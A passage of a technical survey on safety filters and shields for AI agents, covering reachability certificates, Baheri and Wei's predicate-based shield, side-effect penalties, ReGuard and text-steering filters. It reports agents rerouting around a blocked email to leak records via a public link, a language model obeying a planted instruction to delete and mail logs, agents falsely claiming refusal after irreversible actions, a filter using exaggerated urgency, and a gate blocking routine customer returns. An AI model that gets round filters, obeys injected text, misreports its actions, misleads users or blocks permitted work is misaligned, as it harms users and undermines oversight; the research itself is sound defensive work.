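When the owner switches the shield on, it correctly blocks the email every time. The assistant still has records to deliver, so it takes the quicker of the two remaining routes and creates a public link. All of the next 1,000 episodes end with a patient's records open to anyone with the link. $P(\text{reach } M)$ rises from 1% in the log to 100% with the shield on, although the classifier is the same and $P(\text{reach } \hat F)$ is 0.

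The assistant can end up on a different route just by continuing with its task, without looking for a loophole. Researchers who have measured such rerouting in real agents call the resulting penalty the "verifier tax". The accuracy figure was correct for the states the old assistant visited, but the shield changed which states the assistant visits.

Methods that calibrate a filter on past runs face the same problem. Many assume *exchangeability*, which roughly means that new runs are statistically interchangeable with the old ones. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that filtering can violate this assumption if the calibration runs contain no recovery actions. One remedy is to collect runs with the filter on, have people label them, and retrain. This would work quickly in the clinic, because the first shielded episode contains the public link, and once the shield also blocks links, only the portal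 is left. An agent with hundreds of tools may need many more rounds, and each round exposes people to whatever harm the previous round missed.

### What verification of a learned tube certifies

For systems too large for a grid, researchers train a neural network to approximate $V$, and must then account for its errors. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, correct for them by simulation. They run the network's implied policy from random starting states and record the lowest margin along each trajectory, $J = \min_t \ell(s_t)$. A run fails if $J \le 0$. They find the highest value that the network gave to any failing start, keep only the states above that value, and repeat until a whole round of samples contains no failure.

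With 75,683 samples per round, the method can establish that at most 0.1% of the remaining set is unsafe, with a $10^{-16}$ chance of error. One test, in which a car had to avoid a circle of radius 0.25 m, deliberately cut the network's training short. The level settled at 0.37 after four rounds, so a good deal of safe space had to be discarded.

A few bad samples can shrink the set a lot under this method. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, therefore allow some failures. If $k$ of $N$ sampled runs fail, then with confidence $1-\beta$ at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the set is unsafe, provided $\epsilon$ is large enough to satisfy

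$$\sum_{j \le k} \frac{N!}{j!\,(N-j)!}\,(1-\epsilon)^{N-j}\,\epsilon^{j} \ \le\ \beta$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer failures if the true failure rate were $\epsilon$.

Lin and Bansal derive this bound with two methods. *Scenario optimisation* replaces a constraint that must hold almost everywhere with the same constraint at randomly sampled points, and can discard a few of them. *Conformal prediction* uses the ranking of past scores to bound a new one. The two methods give the same result here, and they prove that a common form of conformal prediction reduces to the scenario approach in general. For three cars that must not collide, they found 731 failures in 3,684,118 samples, or about 0.02%. Accepting a guarantee of 99.974% safety instead of 99.999% let them enlarge the verified volume from 0.56 to 0.81.

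This certifies that the network's policy solves the problem defined by $\ell$. It can't reveal that $\ell$ is wrong, because $\ell$ both defines the avoid set and scores the runs. If $\ell$ omits the person on the crossing, every simulated car that runs her over and stops short of the wall has a positive $J$. The count of failures is zero, and the certificate gets stronger with every sample. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) replaces sampling with a formal bound on the network's error over the whole region of interest, but that bound also holds only for a given margin function.

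The percentage describes states drawn at random from the verified set, not the states a controller will encounter in use. A car whose daily trip happens to begin in the unsafe 0.02% could fail every day.

People could catch the omission by judging the finished runs without using $\ell$. The formula also works with their verdicts in place of $J$. If they find no harm in 299 randomly chosen runs with the filter on, the harm rate for that controller on those tasks is at most 1%, with 95% confidence. Unlike a reach-avoid guarantee, this result would not carry over to another controller. It also covers only harms the judges can recognise from what they see, and nobody can inspect 3.7 million runs.

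### Telling a specification error from other errors

Cao and Bansal detect errors in the dynamics, like the wet road, while the system runs. In one test, a simulated car entered a slippery zone that made it travel 1.5 times as fast as its learned model predicted. The gap between predicted and observed states widened sharply, and their filter steered away earlier.

In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) describe a rival method that adjusts the filter's threshold according to observed errors in the filter's safety predictions. They claim only a "soft" guarantee. In Cao and Bansal's test, the method did not react in time because its error signal stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone. The signal compares the value function with a target computed partly from the same value function, so the two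 can agree even when both are wrong.

Cao and Bansal take the avoid set as given, so their method would also miss an error in specifying it, just as a brake test would not reveal that the set omits the person on the crossing.

Errors of perception can look more like specification errors when the avoid set depends on context. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) writes the margin as $\ell(z; c)$, where $z$ is the state and $c$ is the context, such as the shape of a race track. Changing the track changes the avoid set and therefore the states from which the car can still recover. For the clinic, $c$ could be the patient's consent. If the avoid set covers disclosures without consent and the record wrongly shows that the patient agreed, the error is in the input, and asking the patient would fix it. If the avoid set doesn't depend on consent,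 asking the patient wouldn't help, because the filter doesn't use the answer.

A learned classifier makes it harder to tell which error has occurred. If it labels a harmful email safe, it may have misread the message or learned the wrong rule, and the output is the same in both cases. Better inputs would correct a misreading, but correcting a wrong rule requires new labels.

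## Avoid sets built from hand-chosen facts about the system

An engineer can define the avoid set without a learned classifier by using facts that ordinary software can check, such as whether the agent has write access or has already deleted a file. Baheri and Wei build their shield for tool-using agents this way. They need no labelled examples and obtain a bound on the probability of harm. But someone has to choose the facts, and the bound covers only harms that those facts can describe.

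### From a transcript to sixteen states

Baheri and Wei replace the agent's transcript (every prompt, call and reply so far) with an *abstract state*, which consists of the values of a few predicates. Their file-system sandbox uses four yes-or-no predicates: whether the agent is in the protected directory, whether it holds write capability, whether it has confirmation for the change, and whether it has issued a destructive call. The last stays true once it becomes true, so the state keeps that one piece of history. The four predicates give 16 combinations, and the agent has six tools (`read`, `write`, `delete`, `send`, the permission command `chmod`, and HALT), so the shield has to cover 96 state-action pairs.

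Harm can occur in two ways in the sandbox. The agent can use `chmod` to gain access to production before it has confirmation, and then write or delete there. It can also delete something elsewhere and then call `send`. Both routes end in a permanent, or *absorbing*, unsafe state. HALT leads to a separate end state that counts as safe.

The result is a finite Markov chain with a choice of action at each step. The method assumes that what happens after a call depends only on that call and the four values in the abstract state, not on anything else in the transcript. A model may still use the whole transcript to choose its next call.

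*ProbGuard* (2025) also turns predicates into a Markov chain, but the chain models the agent's behaviour. Its probabilities therefore include the agent's choices, and a new language model would need a new chain. Baheri and Wei leave the choice of action open and estimate only how the environment responds. For example, `delete` has the same effect on a file system whichever agent calls it, as long as the state and the action record everything relevant, such as the path.

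### What the logs contribute

The engineer lists the possible outcomes of each call in each state, and the probabilities come from the logs. Standard confidence bounds assume that the number of records for a tool doesn't depend on the outcomes, but it does if an agent stops using a tool as soon as the tool fails. Baheri and Wei therefore fix a number $n$ for each pair of state and action before looking at any log, and use only the first $n$ outcomes. If a pair has fewer than $n$ records, they treat its probabilities as completely unknown.

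The true probabilities will differ a little from the logged frequencies. With confidence $1-\delta$ for all pairs at once, the absolute differences for each pair add up to at most

$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\ln\frac{(2^k-2)\,R}{\delta}}$$

where $k$ is the number of possible outcomes and $R$ is the number of pairs whose outcome is uncertain. For $n$ = 1,000, $k$ = 2, $R$ = 200 and $\delta$ = 0.05, the logarithm is $\ln 8{,}000 \approx 8.99$ and $\beta$ is about 0.134. Since probabilities sum to one, whatever one outcome gains another must lose, so at most half of this, 0.067, can move from one outcome to the other.

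Suppose one of the two outcomes is harmful and all 1,000 records show the other. The method's upper bound on the chance of harm is still 6.7%. If the shield lets a controller make this call ten times, the worst-case risk is about 50%, and bringing that risk below 5% would take roughly 170,000 records. Much of this margin comes from using a general-purpose inequality. With the same allowance for error, an exact bound for an outcome that never occurred in 1,000 tries is 0.8%.

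All the probability distributions within $\beta$ of the logged frequencies form a confidence set $C(s,a)$. Write $W_j(s)$ for the bound on the risk with $j$ steps left, which is 1 in unsafe states and 0 after HALT. Elsewhere

$$W_j(s) = \max_{a \in D(s)}\ \max_{q \in C(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'} q(s')\, W_{j-1}(s')$$

This is the earlier recursion for risk behind a shield, with a second maximum added. The second maximum selects the most dangerous environment consistent with the logs by shifting at most $\beta/2$ of probability mass from the least risky outcomes to the riskiest.

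Baheri and Wei prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the logs, no controller that obeys the shield has a risk above $W_T$ at the starting state of a $T$-step task. The bound covers controllers that randomise or change their behaviour over time. The confidence sets don't depend on the shield, so the engineer can use the same logs to choose the shield and to certify it.

A shield that permits only HALT always qualifies, with a certified risk of zero. To find a useful shield, the algorithm starts by permitting every action and removes one at a time until the risk bound is within the budget. It gives priority to removals that greatly reduce risk and barely hinder the task, and it keeps the goal reachable where possible.

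Baheri and Wei ran the first test on a 7-by-7 grid whose true probabilities they knew. With 12,000 logged episodes and a risk budget of 10%, the certified risk was 7.2%, while the true worst case was 0.9%. They repeated the test with 100 fresh datasets at each of two log sizes, and the true risk never exceeded the certified risk. However, the shield was so cautious that it forbade 50.5% of the available pairs. It would have forbidden only 25.5% if it could have used the discarded records.

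### The file-system sandbox

For the sandbox, Baheri and Wei logged 4,000 episodes of a scripted agent whose task was to make an authorised change in production. The agent was competent and never took either route to harm. They then built five shields from these logs and ran each against an adversary, a controller that tries to cause harm using only permitted calls.

| Shield | Certified risk | Harm by the adversary | Pairs forbidden |
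|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids pairs with fewer than 10 records | None given | 0% | 80.2% |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.00 | 0% | 8.3% |
| Takes logged frequencies as exact | 0.00 | 100% | 0% |
| Certifies only the agent that produced the logs | 0.00 | 100% | 0% |
| Worst case consistent with the logs | 0.00 | 0% | 4.2% |

A competent agent completed 99% of its tasks behind every one of them.

The shield that treats logged frequencies as exact probabilities gives probability zero to any outcome that never occurred. The logs contained no harm, so it calculated zero risk and forbade nothing, and the adversary then caused harm every time. When a pair has too few records, the worst-case shield treats every listed outcome as possible and blocks the call if harm could follow. It needed to forbid only about four of the 96 pairs.

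Baheri and Wei point out that this works even when the logs contain no failures, which is an advantage when one failure means a deleted database. However, the knowledge of the hazard has to come instead from the engineer's list of outcomes.

They then put seven controllers behind the worst-case shield without refitting it. These were the scripted agent and Qwen2.5 language models of three sizes (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters), with each size run at two randomness settings. Each controller ran 150 episodes. In 39 of the 150, the first file the agent read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. Without the shield, the share of episodes that ended in harm ranged from zero to 84.7% across controllers, while with it none of the 1,050 episodes ended in harm.

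The shield's effect on task success varied by model. At the less random setting, the 7B model followed the hidden instruction far enough to cause harm in 31 of 39 attacked episodes. The shield blocked only the injected deletions, and the model's success rate stayed at 55.3%. The 3B model's success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7% because it tended to change permissions before getting confirmation, and when the shield blocked that call and prompted the model again, it went back to get the confirmation. The 1.5B model, also at the less random setting, always started with the forbidden `chmod` and never completed a task, with or without the shield.

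Zero failures in 150 episodes is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 2%, at 95% confidence. For all 1,050 episodes the limit is 0.29%, but it applies to the average of the seven controllers' rates, and one controller's rate could be well above it. At 0.29%, a company that runs 100,000 tasks a month would have 290 harmful ones. The 7B model caused no harm in its 39 attacked episodes, which is compatible with a rate of up to 7.4%, and that limit covers only this one kind of attack.

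The certificate does not depend on these counts, and it is stronger because it covers controllers that nobody has tested. The experiment is better read as a check that the software conforms to the theorem. It can't show whether the theorem covers the right harms, because Baheri and Wei built the sandbox themselves and defined harm in it using the same facts that the shield tracks.

### What the engineer has to get right

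The certificate takes four things from the engineer: the predicates, the possible outcomes of each call, the set of unsafe states, and the claim that HALT is safe. (Whether a gate can enforce a given policy at all is a separate question, which Ray takes up in concurrent work.)

If the next state depends on something in the transcript that the predicates omit, the bound may be wrong. Baheri and Wei test for this by checking whether the outcomes of a call also depend on the previous abstract state. With all four predicates, none of the 15 pairs with enough data showed this dependence. When they deleted the confirmation predicate, four of seven did. They conclude that the test can "refute a predicate set, never certify one." It covers only pairs that the logged agent visited, and it can miss a dependence on anything further back.

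Passing the test is weak evidence that hidden history can be ignored. If hidden history can change the outcome probabilities by a total of $\eta$, the bound rises by up to $T\eta/2$. The sandbox allows ten steps and a risk of 5%, so an $\eta$ of 0.01 could use up all of the allowed risk. But when Baheri and Wei shuffled the sandbox data to remove any real dependence, chance alone could produce differences of about 0.20. The test would need far more data to detect a dependence small enough to ignore.

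The test also misses some omissions no matter how much data it has. It finds missing facts that change what happens next, but the fact that makes an act harmful may change nothing in the system. In the clinic example, the mail server delivers the test results to the patient's sister whether or not the patient agreed. If the engineer leaves out consent, the next abstract state still depends only on the current one and the call. The Markov assumption therefore holds, the test passes and the certificate is valid, but the assistant still breaches patients' privacy.

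**The possible outcomes.** Leaving out an outcome that can happen breaks the guarantee, while adding one that can't happen only loosens the bound. On the grid, listing every state as a possible outcome of every call roughly doubled $\beta$.

Such omissions are easy to make even with familiar tools. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) classifies tool calls by how fully they can be undone. The paper's draft registry listed `git_commit`, which saves a version of a project, as fully restorable. When Waghmare and Sufi tried the documented undo during an unfinished merge of two versions, it restored the files and the branch but lost the record that a merge was in progress. An engineer who trusted the documentation would have left that outcome off the list.

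As with any avoid set, the bound covers all real harm only if the unsafe states include every harmful state. If one is missing, we can't identify it from the logs.

In the model, HALT is harmless by assumption from every state that isn't already unsafe. This is true by construction in the sandbox, but it would be false for an agent that has taken a website down for an update and halts before bringing it back up. It would also be false for the agent that set up the mail-forwarding rule, because the rule keeps working after the agent halts. The engineer can fix the mail-forwarding case by treating the state as unsafe from the moment the rule exists. But if an engineer overlooks such a case, the shield that permits only HALT still gets a certified risk of zero.

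HALT also has to take effect before the call runs. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of whether agents recognise when not to act, describes agents that take an irreversible action and then claim to have refused. The shield prevents this for forbidden calls because the surrounding software intercepts the call itself and doesn't rely on what the model writes about it.

### Irreversibility as a stand-in for harm

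Baheri and Wei describe an unsafe state as one in which a harmful or irreversible call has occurred. Their mathematics requires only that once a harm has occurred, it remains true that it occurred. For example, "The agent has disclosed the results" remains true even if the sister deletes the email. But an engineer deciding which calls belong in the avoid set may be tempted to use irreversibility as the criterion, because it seems easier to check than consent or deception.

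Irreversibility and harm can each occur without the other. Suppose a patient asks for her own test results and the assistant emails them to her. Nobody can unsend the message, but sending it was the assistant's job. Now suppose the assistant suspends a nurse's access to patient records at the start of a night shift and restores it in the morning. The access list is the same as before, but the nurse spent the night unable to look up anyone's allergies.

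The lost night is irreversible in a broad sense, but so are the emailed results and every other call that takes up someone's time. If the criterion were read that broadly, it would put nearly everything in the avoid set.

### Penalties for lost options

Research on reinforcement learning had already tried a more ambitious version of the idea. The aim was to make an agent avoid damage in general, without anyone listing the kinds of damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure how many states the agent has put out of reach. Let $\rho(x;y)$ be 1 if the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$ and 0 if it can't. (They also use a version that gives less credit to states that take longer to reach.) The penalty compares the current state $s_t$ with a baseline state $s'_t$:

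$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y \in S} \max\{0,\ \rho(s'_t; y) - \rho(s_t; y)\}$$

A folder with three files and no backups has eight possible states, since each file either exists or is gone for good. All eight are reachable at the start. After the agent deletes one file, four states remain reachable and the penalty is 4/8. After it deletes all three, one state remains reachable and the penalty is 7/8. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the start, gives the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases, so an agent that has deleted one file has no reason to keep the others.

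Krakovna and colleagues use small grid environments to show that the choice of baseline matters just as much. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent takes a sushi dish off a conveyor belt before a hungry customer can eat it, because eating is irreversible. A software agent with the same penalty might stop colleagues from deleting their own files. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, an agent tasked with rescuing a vase from the belt collects its reward and then puts the vase back to be smashed, because the vase breaks in the baseline. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step avoids both problems. But if the agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

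These are penalties and don't define an avoid set. Krakovna and colleagues subtract a multiple of $d$ from the reward because a strict ban on irreversible change would stop an agent from breaking eggs for an omelette, even if someone wanted one. But a large enough reward outweighs any penalty, so the penalty doesn't give a reach-avoid guarantee a fixed set of states to exclude.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachable states with attainable goals. They give the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalise action $a$ by

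$$\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

where $Q_i$ is the most (discounted) reward the agent could still earn on goal $i$, and $\varnothing$ is doing nothing. The hope is that an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will also preserve its ability to pursue the right one, once its designers work out what that is. The goals in their experiments were random, and as few as five were enough to make the agent avoid pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner.

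The penalty uses an absolute value because an agent that disables its own off-switch gains ability, and a penalty on losses alone would allow that. Planning agents with this penalty behaved well in all five test environments, while relative reachability in its original form failed in two. Turner and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to the baseline and the absolute value, and expect relative reachability to pass if it uses the same ones.

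It was unclear whether any of this would work outside small grids. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live and die by simple rules, and concluded that both measures needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) reported that an agent with a single random auxiliary goal completed its tasks in SafeLife and avoided many side effects.

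However well the method scales, semantically harmful and harmless actions can receive the same penalty. In the folder example, deleting a stale cache and deleting the only copy of the payroll both receive a penalty of 4/8. Emailing the test results makes the "not sent" states unreachable whether or not the patient agreed. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value and learning the weights from human feedback, but then people still have to say what matters. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) extend the attainable-utility penalty to language-model agents and guarantee a limit on the rate of bad outcomes. Their method has to observe a loss after each action, so someone still has to define what counts as bad.

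### Gates that ask whether a call can be undone

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) places these penalties in the same line of research as recent run-time guards for tool calls. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) describe one such guard in *POLAR*. A person writes a table of which tool undoes which, and with what loss. Before each call that changes something, the guard looks for a sequence of calls that would reverse it, scores the sequence from 0 to 1 by its weakest step, and blocks the call if the score is below 0.80 or no sequence exists.

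Kang and colleagues tested a gate that relies on irreversibility alone, using six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. The average task reward rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and setting. On the airline tasks, it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for four of the six models. On the shop tasks it often fell, and for gpt-oss-120B it dropped from 0.455 to 0.213. The gate blocked that model's attempts to return delivered items 150 times and to exchange them 103 times. Customers ask for returns and exchanges every day, and Kang and colleagues consider these refusals a plausible cause of the losses.

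The search for an inverse may have contributed little even to the airline gains. In a separate run with one model, a version of the gate that refused nearly every change gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures neither overall safety nor whether the user authorised the action.

Waghmare and Sufi make a more limited claim for reversibility. They sort tool calls into five classes, from no effect to irreversible, and recommend using the classes in addition to checks on permission and severity. They warn that an action may do serious harm before someone compensates for it. Undoing an action can also do harm. In one experiment, an agent edited a file, a colleague then edited another paragraph, and restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work in all four variants of the file. Merging the versions kept the colleague's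 paragraph and removed only the agent's edit. Their scheme also handles the case of the nurse, but it does so by naming a harm by hand, since it puts all changes of access in the second-highest class whether or not someone can reverse them.

Their software also includes a hand-chosen fact about history. Once an agent has read data, any call that could send data out counts as irreversible unless every destination is on an approved list. This kind of predicate would catch the agent that reads the payroll file and then posts to a public channel. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks, including 29 in which an attack succeeded and they could identify the call responsible. The rule would have paused all 29 for approval, while a simple rule that pauses every write would have paused 18. On 1,209 harmless runs it triggered 1,904 approval requests, only nine more than the simple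 rule. But all 11 of the extra catches depended on one decision about what the predicate means, which was to treat a visit to a web page as a possible way for data to leak. When Waghmare and Sufi reversed that decision, the number fell back to 18.

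## Safety filters trained on measured outcomes of a language model's actions

An engineer who can't list the relevant facts in advance may still be able to measure a harm when it happens. In a simulator, a language model can act many thousands of times while software records which runs end in a crash or an overspent budget. A filter can then learn from those records which actions lead to harm, without anyone having to specify which sentences or intermediate steps are dangerous.

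In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac argue that we can't assess an AI model's output in isolation because its consequences depend on how people respond to it. In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. If the chatbot just says to take a bowl, the child may put a metal one in the microwave. The advice looks harmless, but specifying a microwave-safe bowl would prevent this accident.

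Their model of this loop includes the state of the world, the person's beliefs and intentions, and the AI's internal state $z$. They define safety as the continued satisfaction of the person's critical needs, such as avoiding injury or financial ruin. The value function is the earlier one with a person added:

$$V(z) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{\pi_H}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(z_t)$$

Here $\pi$ is the AI's policy and $\pi_H$ is the worst behaviour by the person that the designers' assumptions allow. If those assumptions allow any behaviour, the child may microwave a metal bowl whatever the AI answers, so no answer is safe. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest that designers could assume people won't behave recklessly, such as by taking a harmful action while aware of its consequences.

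They prove that a filter with an accurate monitor keeps the system out of every state that the AI infers to be a failure. They distinguish this inferred set from the true failure set, much as $\hat F$ differs from $F$. A driver-assistance system can detect a collision, but a chatbot that makes a racist remark may not detect how the remark affects the user. If it doesn't, the user is harmed even though the theorem holds.

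### How ReGuard learns from outcomes

*Human-AI Safety* is a proposal and includes no trained filter. Pandya and colleagues built one in 2025 and called it ReGuard, short for "recovery guardrail". Its only input is text, such as a description of a road or the contents of a shopping page. A small language model with about one billion parameters encodes this text as a *latent state* $z$, the network's vector representation of what it has observed. The simulator computes the margin from the true state $s$. For driving, the margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, and for shopping it is the budget minus the cart total.

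Training estimates $Q(z,a)$, the worst margin that will follow if the agent takes action $a$ now and the best safety policy takes over afterwards. The network learns to satisfy the *discounted safety Bellman equation*:

$$Q(z,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s') + \gamma\,\min\{\ell(s'),\ \max_{a'} Q(z',a')\}$$

where $s'$ and $z'$ are the next true state and latent state, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. With $\gamma = 1$ this becomes the undiscounted equation, which any constant below the lowest margin also satisfies. Discounting rules these constants out. If we put such a constant $c$ in place of $Q$ on the right-hand side, the result is $(1-\gamma)\ell(s') + \gamma c$, which is larger than $c$. Discounting also shrinks the largest error by at least 1% on each exact pass, so repeated passes converge to the one right answer.

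However, a discounted filter can miss a distant failure. Suppose an agent has committed to payments that will leave an account $100 below its minimum balance, and until then the balance stays $1,000 above the minimum. One step before the shortfall, the value is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × (−100) = −89, so the filter flags the failure. Ten steps before, the value is about +5, so the filter classifies the state as safe although the shortfall is unavoidable. Discounting can't cause the opposite error of classifying a safe state as unsafe. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 would extend the warning to about 95 steps, but training would converge more slowly.

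A language model already scores each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and Pandya and colleagues retrain the model so that this score becomes $Q$. The same network then serves as both the filter's monitor and its fallback, or recovery policy. Pandya and colleagues don't formally guarantee that the network's estimates are right, but they note that methods such as conformal prediction could verify the filter after training.

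### Results for driving, shopping and advice

In the driving task, a simulated car travels at a constant 10 m/s, and every half-second the model chooses left, straight or right. The car must pass two round obstacles and reach the end of the track. Because the task has a goal, training uses a reach-avoid version of the equation, which also gives credit for reaching the goal before any failure. Each system in the table steered the car throughout.

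| System | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with access to the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard, reading text | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on an AI judge's view of each action | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal thinking, no extra training | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, no extra training | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard therefore did about eight percentage points worse when working from text instead of the true state. The general-purpose models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones might do better.

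The AI judge rated actions one at a time and was often wrong about their consequences. When Pandya and colleagues instead rewarded the same kind of model for copying the filter that had access to the true state, the model reached the goal in 81.9% of runs. So labels on single actions can be enough for training if they already account for where each action leads.

ReGuard was less reliable as a monitor. It approved 99% of the actions after which its recovery policy kept the car safe, but flagged only 56% of those after which recovery failed. Its *miss rate*, the share of harmful actions that a filter allows, was therefore 44%. Pandya and colleagues conclude that the network overestimates its ability to recover.

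In the $50 shopping task, ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without any extra training. The small model that ReGuard started from succeeded with five. Eight carts are too few for a precise comparison, since seven successes out of eight are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 47% to nearly 100%. Removing the most expensive items first also solves the task exactly, without any learning. The experiment is still a useful test of whether a filter can learn such a strategy from a web page and a final total.

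In the third task, ReGuard advised a driver simulated by another language model. Pandya and colleagues put the correct steering choice in ReGuard's prompt, so the task tested whether ReGuard could persuade the driver. When ReGuard spoke only if its monitor flagged the driver's intended action, safe arrivals rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a second simulated driver, which did the opposite of any advice that didn't sound urgent, safe arrivals rose from 26.4% to 41.6%.

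According to ReGuard's prompt, this second driver would listen only to urgent advice, and in one example ReGuard stressed the danger and put the recommended action in capitals. The margin measured only distance to obstacles and road edges, so a false claim of urgency carried no penalty. If people object to being misled by a driving assistant, the avoid set should also include deception, but a simulator that reports only crashes will not add it.

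### Why a next-step monitor intervenes too late

Many guardrails learn from a simpler label that records only whether the next state is a failure. In the equation for $Q$, this corresponds to checking the sign of $\ell(s')$ and ignoring what happens after $s'$.

Suppose the car is 14 m from the edge of the track and heading straight at it. The car covers 5 m per step and its turning radius is 12 m, so it needs about 12 m to turn away. If it goes straight for one more step, it will be 9 m from the edge and too close to avoid leaving the track. A next-step monitor allows this step because the car will still be on the track. It also allows the next one, which takes the car to 4 m, and raises the alarm only then, about 8 m too late. A monitor based on an accurate $Q$ would raise the alarm at 14 m, while the car can still turn away.

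Pandya and colleagues tested this with a version of LlamaGuard, a guardrail that classifies text as safe or unsafe. They retrained it on 200,000 driving examples to predict whether the next state would be a failure, then used it to monitor three language models of different sizes. The retrained LlamaGuard could only stop a run, so it did not raise the rate of safe arrivals. Adding a recovery policy barely helped, even the one that had reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it steered the whole way. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models and was not retrained for any of them.

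### When refusing is enough

LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate in that comparison, but only because the simulation ended whenever LlamaGuard refused an action. The simulated car has no brakes, and a real car would have kept moving after the refusal.

We can decide whether refusing is safe by treating it as one more action, $\varnothing$, and checking whether $Q(z,\varnothing) \ge 0$. A guardrail can rely less on refusal when the agent has already started more processes that will continue without it. For the email that discloses a patient's results, refusing prevents the disclosure. Refusing isn't enough for the shopping agent, because the cart goes to checkout after a fixed number of steps and the user then pays for everything still in it.

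Recovery also carries a risk, because the filter acts on the user's behalf. Suppose a cart holds a $28 pair of reading glasses and three $10 books, the budget is $50, and there is time to remove only one item. Removing a book leaves a margin of $2, and removing the glasses leaves $20. A recovery policy that maximises the margin removes the glasses, even though they may be the only item the user needed.

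### Avoid sets made from labels on text

*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) applies similar mathematics to the text a model writes. It treats a response as a trajectory with one step per token. The state is the vector that the model's twentieth layer computes for the latest token. The margin is 0.5 minus a classifier's estimate of the probability that the text so far is offensive. The classifier was trained on about 58 million tweets.

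Their value function is the lowest margin the response will reach without intervention. It leaves out the maximum over actions, so a negative value means that offensive text is coming but may still be avoidable. When the value falls to a threshold, the filter tries small random changes to the vector and keeps the one with the highest value.

With Llama-2-7B, the monitor caught 98% of the responses that ended up offensive and passed 75% of the others. Across models, it gave an average of seven to ten tokens of warning, while a classifier that reads only finished text couldn't give any. Steering made 54% to 85% of the otherwise offensive responses inoffensive, depending on the model.

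The same classifier defined the avoid set and scored these results, so any response it wrongly labeled inoffensive counted as a success. A response could also count as safe without making much sense. One steered response included a question about how you would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm". Karnik and Bansal acknowledge that steering made some models less coherent.

They also acknowledge that the classifier doesn't cover misinformation, encouragement of self-harm or jailbreak attacks. Their data suggest that these gaps may matter, since the classifier marked only 0.4% to 4.1% of the unsteered models' responses as offensive on a test set of 3,000 prompts written as harmful instructions. Some models may have refused, but the classifier would also have passed politely worded help with a crime.

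Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, use a *control barrier function*, which is a margin function combined with a limit on how fast the margin may fall. Their margin $h$ comes from a classifier that scores text as positive, neutral or negative, and equals the positive score minus the larger of the other two. The filter allows a next token only if

$$h(\text{text with the token}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(\text{text so far})$$

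If $h$ is now 0.8 and $\alpha$ is 0.3, the next token must keep $h$ at 0.56 or more. With $\alpha = 1$, the filter only forbids a negative $h$. Text that the classifier scores as positive at the start keeps a positive score, as long as some token passes the test at every step.

The experiment in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2025) treats neutral text as undesirable too, so "Your appointment is at three" could fail. The paper cautions that the classifier learned from whole texts and may misjudge unfinished ones. A filter that checks each token could also block "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!" before the compliment appears. The paper therefore adds a version that generates several tokens before checking them.

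Later work strengthens the control method but still relies on a classifier or a similar function to define the avoid set. *BarrierSteer* (2026) defines its safe set with a learned classifier on the model's internal states. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) keeps the text a set distance from the classifier's toxicity threshold to allow for modelling errors and disturbances. That margin can't help if the classifier gives a harmful message a toxicity score near zero. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* proves that a filter can turn any function that meets mild assumptions into a control barrier function by controlling only the first token. This result holds whether or not the function measures harm.

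| Filter | What receives the label | Source of the label | A harm the label misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReGuard, driving | The car's position | Simulator | Misleading the driver |
| ReGuard, shopping | The cart total | Arithmetic on prices | Removing an item the user needs |
| Karnik and Bansal | The response so far | Classifier trained on tweets | A polite disclosure of test results |
| Miyaoka and Inoue | The text so far | Sentiment classifier | A cheerful lie |

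Text labels do not need a simulator, and they suit harms caused by the words themselves, such as insults. An outcome label for an insult would have to measure how much it hurt the reader. For a payment or a disclosure, the wording matters much less, and an outcome label is better if one is available.

### What a privacy breach would require

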